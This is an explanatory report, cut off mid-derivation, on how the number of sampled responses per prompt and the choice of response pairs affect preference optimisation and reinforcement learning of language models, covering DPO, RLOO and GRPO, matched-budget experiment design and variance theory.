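# Number of sampled responses per prompt and pair selection in preference optimisation

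## How models are trained on several responses to one prompt

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. By the time it starts, the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference optimisation then makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Many methods do this by comparing several responses to the same prompt. The model generates the responses, a person or a program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters shifts probability toward those that scored well. Much the same procedure trains models to solve mathematics and programming problems, where it is more often called reinforcement learning. In this report, N is the number of responses sampled for one prompt; other symbols used in papers include G, K, k and n.

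The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, the policy defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. The probability of a response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), which the model generates one after another. Sampling means drawing a response from this distribution, so sampling N times with the same prompt can produce N different responses.

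### One prompt, four responses

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the policy samples four responses. Responses A and D give the correct answer, 408, while B and C give other numbers. A program compares each final answer with 408 and scores responses A to D as 1, 0, 0, 1. A score from an automatic check like this is called a *verifiable reward*.

No such program exists for a summary or a piece of advice. There a *reward model* stands in for human preference: a second model, often a language model with a new output layer, that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. The usual way to build one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) lay it out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from people who look at two responses and pick the better. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links those choices to scores r:

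$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change them.

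Once the four responses have scores, there are two main routes from the scores to a better policy.

### The offline route: pairs and the DPO loss

Offline methods sample and score responses before training begins, producing a fixed dataset of triples, each with a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In the original outline by Rafailov and colleagues, the starting model generates two responses per prompt and people mark the one they prefer. When a reward model does the marking instead, it is practical to sample more than two. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, sample several responses to each prompt, take the highest-scored one as chosen and pick a random one as rejected.

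Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the standard way to train on such pairs. Its loss comes from a goal that older methods already had, which is to maximise the expected reward while staying close to a fixed *reference model* π_ref:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The reference is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, which is also where the policy starts. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through ρ(y), the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference:

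$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y) + \log Z(x)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over all possible responses that nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model during training:

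$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big).$$

Each ratio ρ measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41 with β = 0.5 but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore lets the policy drift further from the reference before the loss flattens out.

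The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. Its weight is largest when the policy, relative to the reference, still favours y_l. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model's text could degenerate.

### The online route: advantages within the group

In online training, the policy samples new responses at every training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes this as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating, in which each updated policy produces the next batch of training data.

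The simplest update, REINFORCE, multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by its reward. This works on average but is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, it raises the probabilities of A and D but does nothing directly to those of B and C, and on an easy prompt almost every response gets the same push. The remedy is to subtract from each reward a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward the policy would normally get on this prompt. The result is the *advantage*. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains an extra network, the critic, to help estimate advantages. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that PPO can then require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the critic and the reward model.

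The other responses to the same prompt can do the critic's job. In RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which Ahmadian and colleagues took up from earlier work by Kool and colleagues, the baseline for response i is the mean reward of the remaining N − 1:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, which makes the estimate unbiased. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also notes that the estimate is unbiased. The documentation of the Swift training library, under *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, gives an equivalent form that is quicker to compute: N/(N − 1) times the difference between the reward and the mean reward of the whole group.

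GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) comes from Zhihong Shao and colleagues, who introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

In both methods the number of responses that share a prompt is the *group size*, which is just N again. For the four answers to 17 × 24 the group mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is also 1/2, which gives:

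| Response | Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |

(The standard deviation here divides by N. The version that divides by N − 1 would give ±0.87 in the last column.)

On this group, the two methods' advantages differ only by a factor of 1.5, which a change in the learning rate could offset. But the factor depends on the rewards. If only A had been right, its advantage would be 1 under RLOO and 1.73 under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes how much weight a prompt gets relative to other prompts. If all four rewards had been equal, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

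The advantage then multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a clumsy intermediate step in A becomes more likely along with the correct answer. Both methods can include a penalty for drifting from a reference model. RLOO subtracts it from the reward, and GRPO adds it to the loss. Hugging Face's open-source library TRL sets GRPO's penalty to zero by default, according to its manual page, *GRPO Trainer*.

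Data are *on-policy* if the current version of the policy generated them, and *off-policy* if an older version or a different model did. DPO on a stored dataset uses off-policy data, as does, to a smaller degree, an online method that takes several update steps on one batch.

### Three choices

Training a model this way requires choosing how many responses to sample, which of them to pair, and whether to compute the loss on two responses at a time or on the whole list. The four responses above show why each choice matters.

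With N = 2, the policy might have produced only A and B, one right and one wrong, which would have given the update a contrast to use. It might also have produced B and C, both wrong, and the samples would have been wasted. Two of the six possible pairs from these four responses contain no contrast. Sampling all four secures the contrast and gives a steadier estimate of how hard the prompt is, but it takes twice as many samples, and the same four could have been split between two prompts.

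Pairing is easier to see with finer scores. Suppose a reward model that also judges the explanation gives the same responses, A to D, scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. A *best-versus-worst pair* sets A against B and leaves C and D unused, although the policy has already generated them and the reward model has already scored them. A *best-versus-random pair* sets A against B, C or D with equal probability, so two responses again go unused, and the score gap can be 0.7, 0.5 or 0.1. One time in three the rejected response is D, and the loss then pushes down a correct answer relative to a slightly better one. Training on all six possible pairs would use every response, but it would take more computation and include some pairs with very close scores. With the checker's scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, A ties with D and B ties with C, so four pairs count equally as best versus worst and the other two provide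 no preference.

Some methods do not pair responses. RAFT, one of the baselines in *Back to Basics*, fine-tunes the policy on only the best-ranked of the N responses. Here it would train on A and ignore the other three, which Ahmadian and colleagues criticise as wasteful.

The third choice is the loss. The DPO loss is *pairwise*. It uses which of two responses won but not by how much, so A over B (a gap of 0.7) and A over D (a gap of 0.1) count the same. A *listwise* loss takes all N responses at once. One version by Sun and colleagues converts the reward model's scores into shares that add up to 1. For the scores above, the shares are roughly 0.33, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.30. Training moves the policy's own preferences, measured against the reference as in DPO, toward the same split, so every response and the size of every gap affect the result. Other listwise losses use less of this information.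 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one, RRHF, that ranks all N responses but uses only their order.

RLOO and GRPO also use the whole group. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as contrasting all the right answers in the group with all the wrong ones (two against two in this example), whereas DPO contrasts one with one. The choice of loss is also separate from the choice between fresh and stored samples. Sun and colleagues show that a listwise loss on fresh samples can reproduce RLOO exactly, but a trainer could also build pairs from fresh samples or apply a listwise loss to stored ones.

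### The cost of sampling, and where N comes from

These choices matter more because sampling responses is slow. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model with N = 8. Sampling took 66% to 72% of the training time, depending on the task, while scoring took 5% to 13% and the update 21% to 23%. Sampling is slow partly because a model writes one token at a time, and partly because the whole batch has to wait for its slowest response. Three quarters of the responses in their runs stayed within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000.

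The share varies with the workload. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on fairly short responses and 58% on longer ones, and cite other measurements of 70%, 85% and more than 90%. For a much smaller model, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least half, and adds that sampling time grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses. So doubling N comes close to doubling what is usually the largest item on the bill. (All of these figures are for online training. With DPO on a stored dataset the sampling happens once, and where people do the scoring, their time may well cost more than the computer's.)

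The values of N in use have surprisingly little justification. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question for *DeepSeekMath*. An example configuration for reasoning models in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 16, and the library's default for GRPO is 8. *Search-E1* (2026), a study of models that answer questions using a search engine, keeps N at 5 because a sweep showed little gain beyond that and because the competing methods also use 5. Matching the other methods is reasonable when comparing them, but it is weak evidence that 5 is the best use of the money.

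*Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trains models to locate items on a screen. Their average scores were 63.4, 63.3 and 63.5 with N = 4, 8 and 32 responses per prompt. The final runs use 8 because 4 might make the gradient unstable and 8 is consistent with recent work.

The intuition behind the larger values is that a bigger group gives a better estimate of the baseline. Wu and colleagues call this the common belief about GRPO, and dispute it. Even if it is right, it does not establish when the better estimate justifies the extra computation. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared N = 4, 8, 16 and 32 on models with 7 billion parameters and found that the best value increased with the compute budget, so a default of 8 or 16 cannot be right for both small and large budgets. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*,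 describe the difficulty as dividing one budget among prompts, responses per prompt and training steps, and observe that practitioners have had no concrete procedure for doing so.

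## What a fixed budget can mean

Raising N from 8 to 16 with every other setting fixed doubles the number of responses the policy generates. If the trained model then scores higher, the gain may come from the larger group or from the extra sampling. Training for twice as many steps at N = 8 would have used about as much compute and might have worked just as well. Separating these explanations requires a *matched-budget comparison*, an experiment in which a specified resource is equal across the settings. Several resources could be matched, and the choice can change the result.

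*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compared the same set of runs under two kinds of fixed budget. At equal numbers of distinct prompts, N = 32 gave the lowest error of the four values tested. At equal computation, the best N rose as the budget grew. The first comparison is useful when good problems are scarce, and the second when GPUs are.

### Seven costs

An experimenter can match at least seven quantities: prompts, sampled responses, reward scores or human labels, pairs or responses in the gradient pass (the computation that updates the model), optimiser steps (the updates themselves), tokens, and wall-clock time.

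Some of these usually rise and fall together. When a reward model or a checker scores every response, the number of scores equals the number of samples. The two numbers differ when labels are expensive. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) generate responses and label only a subset chosen for quality and diversity. They compare the result with standard DPO at the same annotation budget, which leaves the extra sampling uncounted. That can be sensible when annotation is expensive. In *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), GPT-4 annotation for an experiment with 600,000 training inputs cost about $34,000, even though each request showed GPT-4 all the candidate responses side by side instead of one pair at a time.

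Sampling and updating also have different time and memory requirements. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generate N responses but train on only some of them. With a 3-billion-parameter model, their sampling time per token fell 21-fold as the number of responses per GPU rose from 8 to 512, but the update ran out of memory above 32. When hardware has spare capacity, extra responses can therefore take relatively little time to generate but still require too much memory to train on easily.

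Whether generation or training takes more time depends on the task. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) reports that for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generation took far longer than the gradient pass at the same batch size and length limit, because generating token by token requires repeatedly reading the model's weights from memory. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that for models that call software tools, the update took most of the run time even at N = 4.

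Token counts track computation better than response counts do, but they do not measure time. *Scaling Behaviors* estimates computation as 6 × parameters × tokens, which covers one forward and one backward pass. By the same method, generating the tokens would add only about a third to that estimate, although generation often takes most of the running time. Selecting pairs can also take time that none of the other counts include. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing pairs for online DPO with the same labelling and optimisation budgets. Choosing by a measure of uncertainty took about 20 times as long per cycle as choosing at random.

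### An offline example

Suppose a team samples eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts (80,000 responses in total), and a reward model scores them without ties. Pairing the best response to each prompt with the worst gives 10,000 pairs. Pairing the best with each of the other seven gives 70,000. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so using every pair gives 280,000. At N = 2, the same budget of 80,000 responses would cover 40,000 prompts and give 40,000 pairs. The last column below assumes one pass over the data with 64 pairs per update.

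| Design | Prompts | Samples | Pairs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 8, best versus worst | 10,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 | 156 |
| N = 8, best versus each of the rest | 10,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 1,094 |
| N = 8, all pairs | 10,000 | 80,000 | 280,000 | 4,375 |
| N = 2, same samples | 40,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 625 |
| N = 2, same prompts | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 156 |

Two designs with different N cannot have equal numbers of prompts, samples and pairs, because N is the number of samples divided by the number of prompts. They can match on pairs and one of the other two. For instance, taking four pairs from each group of eight responses gives 40,000 pairs from 80,000 samples, but from only 10,000 prompts. If prompts and pairs are kept equal instead, the number of samples grows with N. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), which proposes a pair-selection method whose results improve as N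 rises, lists the compute needed to generate so many responses among its limitations.

Using human judges would change the budget calculation again. Finding the best and worst of eight responses takes ten comparisons, even if the judges never contradict themselves: four to split the responses into winners and losers, three to find the best winner and three to find the worst loser. At N = 8, 10,000 pairs would therefore require 100,000 judgements, whereas at N = 2, 40,000 pairs would require only 40,000.

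Training on the 280,000 pairs takes less computation than their number suggests. The DPO loss depends only on the probability ratio ρ of each response, so a program that handles all 28 pairs of a prompt together computes eight ratios, four times as many as for a single pair. The 28 pairs are also not independent judgements, because they all come from the same eight scores.

In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to divide a budget of 48,000 labelled responses: 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, and 12,000 with four. A reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a listwise loss, the average score from a second reward model rose from 55.2 with two responses per prompt to 55.9 with three and 57.5 with four. Song and colleagues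 concluded that extra responses help more than extra prompts.

Each run used the same number of labels, but these supported 24,000, 48,000 and 72,000 comparisons. Every run also lasted 4,000 steps, so the policy saw each prompt about twice as often with 12,000 prompts as with 24,000. The third and fourth responses came from two other language models, so the longer lists were also more varied. The result is decent evidence for spending labels on longer lists under those conditions, but it does not isolate the effect of N.

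### An online example

In online training, the total number of sampled responses is C = B × N × M, where B is the number of prompts per step, N is the number of responses per prompt and M is the number of steps. A step with 1,024 responses could have 4 responses to each of 256 prompts, or 64 responses to each of 16 prompts. A third option is to keep 256 prompts per step, raise N to 64 and take one-sixteenth as many steps. All three runs below generate the same total from a set of 12,800 prompts.

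| B × N | Responses per step | Steps (M) | Total (C) | Passes over the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 4 | 1,024 | 1,600 | 1,638,400 | 32 |
| 16 × 64 | 1,024 | 1,600 | 1,638,400 | 2 |
| 256 × 64 | 16,384 | 100 | 1,638,400 | 2 |

At equal C, the number of visits to prompts is C/N, so a larger N always means fewer visits. The experimenter can offset the larger N by using fewer prompts per update or by making fewer updates. Going from 256 × 4 to 16 × 64 keeps the batch size and the number of updates, but each update then uses only 16 prompts. Going from 256 × 4 to 256 × 64 keeps the number of prompts per update but allows only 100 updates. These two experiments could easily favour different values of N.

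Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the fixed-batch kind of comparison, splitting 768 responses per step into groups of 8, 16, 24 or 32. Cheng and colleagues ran both kinds. Even when the total is fixed, N can differ between prompts within a run. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) fixes only the mean of N and varies N by prompt difficulty.

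A sweep that raises N from 4 to 64 with B fixed at 256 and M at 1,600 keeps the number of prompt visits and steps the same, but the total number of responses rises 16-fold to 26 million. Such a sweep can show that larger groups make better updates, but not that the improvement justifies the extra sampling.

### What else changes with N

Even when two settings have the same budget, other differences, such as the learning rate, can favour one of them. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Averaging over more responses gives a less noisy gradient, which usually allows larger steps. If an experimenter tunes the rate at a small N and keeps it as N and the batch grow, the larger groups are at a disadvantage. A rate tuned on large batches can also make training on small ones unstable. *Scaling Behaviors* used a rate of 10⁻⁶ throughout, which may have worsened its results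 at N = 32. Experimenters can avoid this by tuning the rate for each batch size or scaling it by a tested rule, such as the square-root rule of Cheng and colleagues.

Repeated passes can work against small N in online training, because at equal C the policy sees each prompt more often and may overfit. Offline, with a fixed number of steps, the design with fewer prompts gets the extra passes, as in the experiment by Song and colleagues. As a rough guide, *Scaling Behaviors* found that, with the total amount of training data fixed, up to 25 passes over a smaller set did no significant harm, while 100 passes led to clear overfitting. The 32 passes in the example above fall between the two. Overfitting may start after fewer passes on a very small set. With only 500 prompts, Cheng and colleagues saw validation scores fall during prolonged training, which they attribute to overfitting. A larger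 prompt set helps, as does tracking scores on held-out prompts throughout the run.

Response length matters in two ways. First, if a reward model favours long answers, the best of 32 will tend to be longer than the best of 2, and a judge with the same bias will then rate the larger N higher. *Dr. SoW* (2024) samples 32 responses per prompt and applies a length threshold before drawing the rejected one at random, which keeps chosen and rejected responses similar in length. Second, a setting that trains the policy to write longer responses uses more tokens for the same C, so counting responses makes it look more efficient than it is. Cheng and colleagues repeated their analysis in tokens and found nearly the same trend, so this second effect seems small in their setup.

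Length limits can also make training unstable. In runs with 768 responses per step, Khatri and colleagues found that this typically happened when 10% to 15% of responses hit the limit. Experimenters should report token counts and the share of responses cut off for each N.

Filtering creates a less visible gap between the number of responses generated and the number used in the gradient pass. A *silent group* is one whose responses all receive the same reward, and many training programs discard such groups. If the policy solves each prompt one time in ten, about 66% of groups are silent with N = 4, and almost none are with N = 64. A program that keeps sampling until it has 256 usable groups of four therefore generates about 2,980 responses per step instead of 1,024. Counting only the responses that reach the gradient pass would understate the number generated at N = 4 by a factor of nearly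 three.

If the program drops silent groups without replacing them, the sampling count stays accurate, but the small-N run trains on smaller batches. Khatri and colleagues faced this problem when comparing their recipe with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that normally refills its batches. Refilling was inefficient in their system, so they generated 1,280 responses per step for DAPO, which left more than 768 after silent groups were dropped. The control is to report both the number of responses generated and the number used for training.

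Unequal tuning favours whatever the team worked on most. If the team tuned all the other hyperparameters at N = 8, a sweep over N may well peak near 8 for that reason alone. The effect is worse for methods that are sensitive to their hyperparameters. Khatri and colleagues found that the best score DAPO could reach depended on its clipping threshold, which limits how far an update can push a token's probability, while an alternative loss called CISPO did about equally well at three different thresholds. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated recent reasoning models under one procedure and found that many reported gains did not hold up against well-tuned baselines. A fair comparison gives each value of N, or each method, the same number of tuning runs.

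Checkpoint choice can favour either small or large N. Suppose a run has levelled off and each evaluation has independent noise with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 4 checkpoints will score on average 1.0 point above the true level, and the best of 16 will score 1.8 points above it. When a small-N run takes more steps for the same C, and the team evaluates at regular step intervals, the run has more checkpoints to choose from, so noise will raise its best score more on average.

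Stopping early also tends to favour small batches, which Khatri and colleagues found could look better at first and fall behind later. The experimenter should fix the number of evaluations and the selection rule in advance, choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its score on another.

Using too few random seeds doesn't bias results in a fixed direction, but when a study tries several values of N and reports the best one, noise inflates its lead. Some of the noise comes from evaluation. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics benchmarks, and single-run scores varied by 5 to 15 points. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so one extra correct answer adds about 3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging does help. With 32 answers per problem, *Consensus as Privileged Context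 for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points between evaluation seeds on a 30-problem test.

But evaluating one trained model many times does not show how a second training run would turn out. *Scaling Behaviors* reports a standard deviation of about 1.5 points over three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 2-point gap between N = 8 and N = 16 would be very weak evidence that one setting is better.

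Khatri and colleagues estimated an error margin of 0.02 for the final pass rate predicted by their fitted curves. The predictions for their four group sizes were 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595, which they reasonably treat as no clear difference. Occasionally the noise is much larger. In one test by Oh and colleagues, random pair selection lowered a model's general ability by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because the runs for some seeds collapsed. An average over such runs mostly reflects how many collapsed, so the result of each run should be reported too.

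### A checklist for reading a study

Start by writing down B, N, M and the size of the prompt set, or prompts, samples and pairs for an offline study. Most of the other counts follow by multiplication. Then find which cost is equal:

| Equal across settings | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Distinct prompts | Which N gets the most out of a limited set of prompts, whatever the sampling costs? |
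| Sampled responses | Is it better to sample more per prompt, or to cover more prompts or take more steps? |
| Scores or labels | Where should a limited annotation budget go? |
| Pairs or responses in the gradient pass | Which examples are most useful to train on, if sampling is free? |
| Optimiser steps | Does a larger group make each update better? |
| Tokens | Which N makes the best use of computation when response lengths differ? |
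| Wall-clock time | Which setting produces a good model soonest on this hardware? |

A study that matches one row may still be poor evidence on another. These checks cover the confounds:

1. Did the learning rate suit each batch size?
2. How many passes over the prompts did each setting make?
3. Did response lengths, or the share of cut-off responses, differ?
4. Does the sample count include responses that the program discarded?
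5. Did every setting get the same amount of tuning?
6. Did the team fix the checkpoint rule in advance, with the same number of evaluations per run?
7. Is the gap between settings larger than the spread between repeated training runs?

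## Theory of how group size affects the gradient

If the number of responses per step, B × N, is fixed, each extra response to one prompt means one fewer response to another. For RLOO, this trade-off can be solved fairly exactly by first rewriting the update.

### A group as a set of comparisons

Let s_i be the gradient of log π(y_i|x), which is the direction in parameter space that makes response i more likely. RLOO's update for one prompt is the average of these directions, each multiplied by its advantage:

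$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\Big)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s_i\,(r_i-r_j).$$

The last sum includes each pair of responses twice, once as s_i(r_i − r_j) and once as s_j(r_j − r_i). Adding the two gives (s_i − s_j)(r_i − r_j), so

$$\hat g=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(s_i-s_j)(r_i-r_j).$$

This is an average over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs in the group. Each pair moves the policy toward its better response and away from its worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards, so tied pairs have no effect. For the four answers to 17 × 24, four of the six pairs contribute. The average over all six is (s_A + s_D − s_B − s_C)/6, which equals the average of the four directions weighted by advantages of ±2/3.

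Statisticians call an average of this kind a *U-statistic*. Sample variance is one example, and sample covariance is another. The formula above computes the sample covariance between direction and reward. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) connected U-statistics to group-based training in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. This connection is useful because Wassily Hoeffding worked out in 1948 how the error of U-statistics behaves.

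Each pair of responses gives an estimate of the gradient whose expected value is the true gradient for the prompt, so changing the group size N affects the noise in RLOO's update but not its expected value. Because the pairs share responses, the noise falls much more slowly as N grows than it would if the pairs were independent.

### Three sources of error

Let V(x) be the policy's expected reward on prompt x, which would make a very good baseline if anyone knew it. Each term of the update splits into two:

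$$s_i\,(r_i-\bar r_{-i}) = s_i\,(r_i-V) \;-\; s_i\,(\bar r_{-i}-V),$$

where r̄₋ᵢ is the mean reward of the other N − 1 responses. The first part is the update with a perfect baseline. The second is the mistake that comes from estimating the baseline. The errors in the two parts are uncorrelated, so their squares simply add. The choice of prompts adds a third error, uncorrelated with the other two. For a step with B prompts, the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true gradient is

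$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BN}+\frac{c_3}{BN(N-1)}.$$

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradients of different prompts disagree, and only more prompts can reduce its term. The c₂ term is the noise from sampling responses and depends only on the total number of responses. The c₃ term comes from the estimated baseline and shrinks fastest as N grows. Zhou and colleagues write this last term as c₃/(BN²), a bound on its order of magnitude. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, gives the exact version above. The two versions differ by a factor of two at N = 2, but the difference hardly matters by N = 16.

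On five tasks, Gong and colleagues measured ratios of c₃ to c₂ between 0.91 and 1.01. If the two are equal, the last two terms add up to c₂/(B(N − 1)), which is exactly the error of N − 1 responses with a perfect baseline. Estimating the baseline therefore has about the same effect as losing one response per group. At N = 2 that is half the sample. At N = 8 it raises the sampling noise by a seventh, and at N = 32 by about 3%. Larger groups do give better baselines, but most of the improvement is achieved by N = 8 or 16. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in the gradient errors of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 500 arithmetic questions. At N = 8 the error was already close to that of the true baseline, and at N = 32 the two were nearly indistinguishable.

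### The best group size

Now fix the number of responses per step at S = B × N and substitute B = S/N. With the c₃/(BN²) term of Zhou and colleagues, the error becomes

$$\frac{1}{S}\Big(c_1N+c_2+\frac{c_3}{N}\Big).$$

The first term grows with N because there are fewer prompts, and the last one shrinks. Setting the derivative c₁ − c₃/N² to zero gives

$$N^*=\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

Using the exact error increases the optimal group size by one, to 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Neither value depends on S, so a team that can generate twice as many responses per step should use all the additional ones for new prompts.

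Gong and colleagues estimated c₃/c₁ at step 150 of training, for 1.5-billion-parameter models and, on the DAPO-Math-17k competition problems, a 7-billion one. (They used only the parameters in the last four blocks of each network, to save computation.) Putting their ratios into the exact formula gives the best N for each task, and also the increase in squared error from choosing a different N with the same number of responses:

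| Task | c₃/c₁ | Best N | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 4 | +19% | 0 | +19% | +73% | +418% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 | +47% | +4% | +1% | +16% | +133% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7 | +49% | +6% | 0 | +8% | +87% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 291 | 18 | +73% | +19% | +4% | 0 | +10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 24 | +78% | +21% | +6% | +1% | +4% |

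The best N varies sixfold between tasks, but the error changes fairly little near it. The default of 8 gives an error within 6% of the minimum on four tasks and 19% above it on the fifth. On the two real mathematics sets, any N from 8 to 64 gives an error within about 10% of the minimum. Differences that small would be hard to detect in a sweep of training runs.

Overshooting is also cheaper than undershooting by the same number. On GSM8K, N = 28 costs about 1% and N = 8 about 4%.

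The ratio is hard to estimate when c₁ is small, as it is on the real datasets. A small pilot sample can easily give a corrected estimate of c₁ that is zero or negative, in which case the formula gives the largest group allowed. Gong and colleagues therefore add a penalty for uncertainty, which keeps N smaller when the pilot is uninformative.

### What the formula assumes

Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the trained policy's expected reward and the best achievable one. Their version of the formula minimises this bound, which grows with the gradient error. They acknowledge that a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller gap. Gong and colleagues minimise the gradient error itself, but only for a single step, and they leave open how to divide a total budget between larger steps and more steps.

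The proof of the bound assumes bounded rewards, a gradient that changes smoothly with the parameters, and a learning rate that is either small and constant or proportional to 1/step. It also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient is large wherever the policy is far from the best achievable reward. This last assumption is hard to reconcile with difficult prompts, because a policy that almost never solves a problem is far from the best reward but gets almost no gradient.

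Both derivations use a simplified algorithm, with one plain gradient step per batch, no clipping, no penalty for drifting from a reference model and no division by the standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues extend parts of the analysis to full GRPO in a supplement. Neither derivation covers Adam, the optimiser that most training runs use.

Zhou and colleagues describe the best N as universal, meaning that it depends on the data and the model but not on the budget or the length of training. It doesn't depend on the length of training partly because they define each constant as its largest value over all possible policies, which cannot change as the policy learns. Gong and colleagues estimated the constants for the current policy instead and found that the best N changed during training. The best N at the first step tended to be too large for later steps, so their method estimates it again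 after 25 steps and then every 50 steps.

The formula's best N does not depend on the budget, which is harder to reconcile with *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, where the best N rose with computation. One possible reason is that the formula assumes an unlimited supply of prompts. With a finite set, B eventually approaches the number of prompts available, the c₁ term shrinks toward zero, and extra responses can only be added to prompts already in the batch. Zhou and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a shift in their own training runs at the largest budget.

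### Right-or-wrong rewards

When each reward is 0 or 1, the update for a single group has a simple form. Suppose k of the N responses are correct. Subtracting the group mean gives each correct response an advantage of 1 − k/N and each wrong one −k/N. Let s̄₊ be the average direction of the correct responses and s̄₋ that of the wrong ones. The update is then

$$\frac1N\Big[k\Big(1-\frac kN\Big)\bar s_+-(N-k)\frac kN\,\bar s_-\Big]=\frac{k(N-k)}{N^2}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

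The standard deviation of k ones and N − k zeros is √(k(N−k))/N, the square root of that coefficient. GRPO divides by it, which leaves

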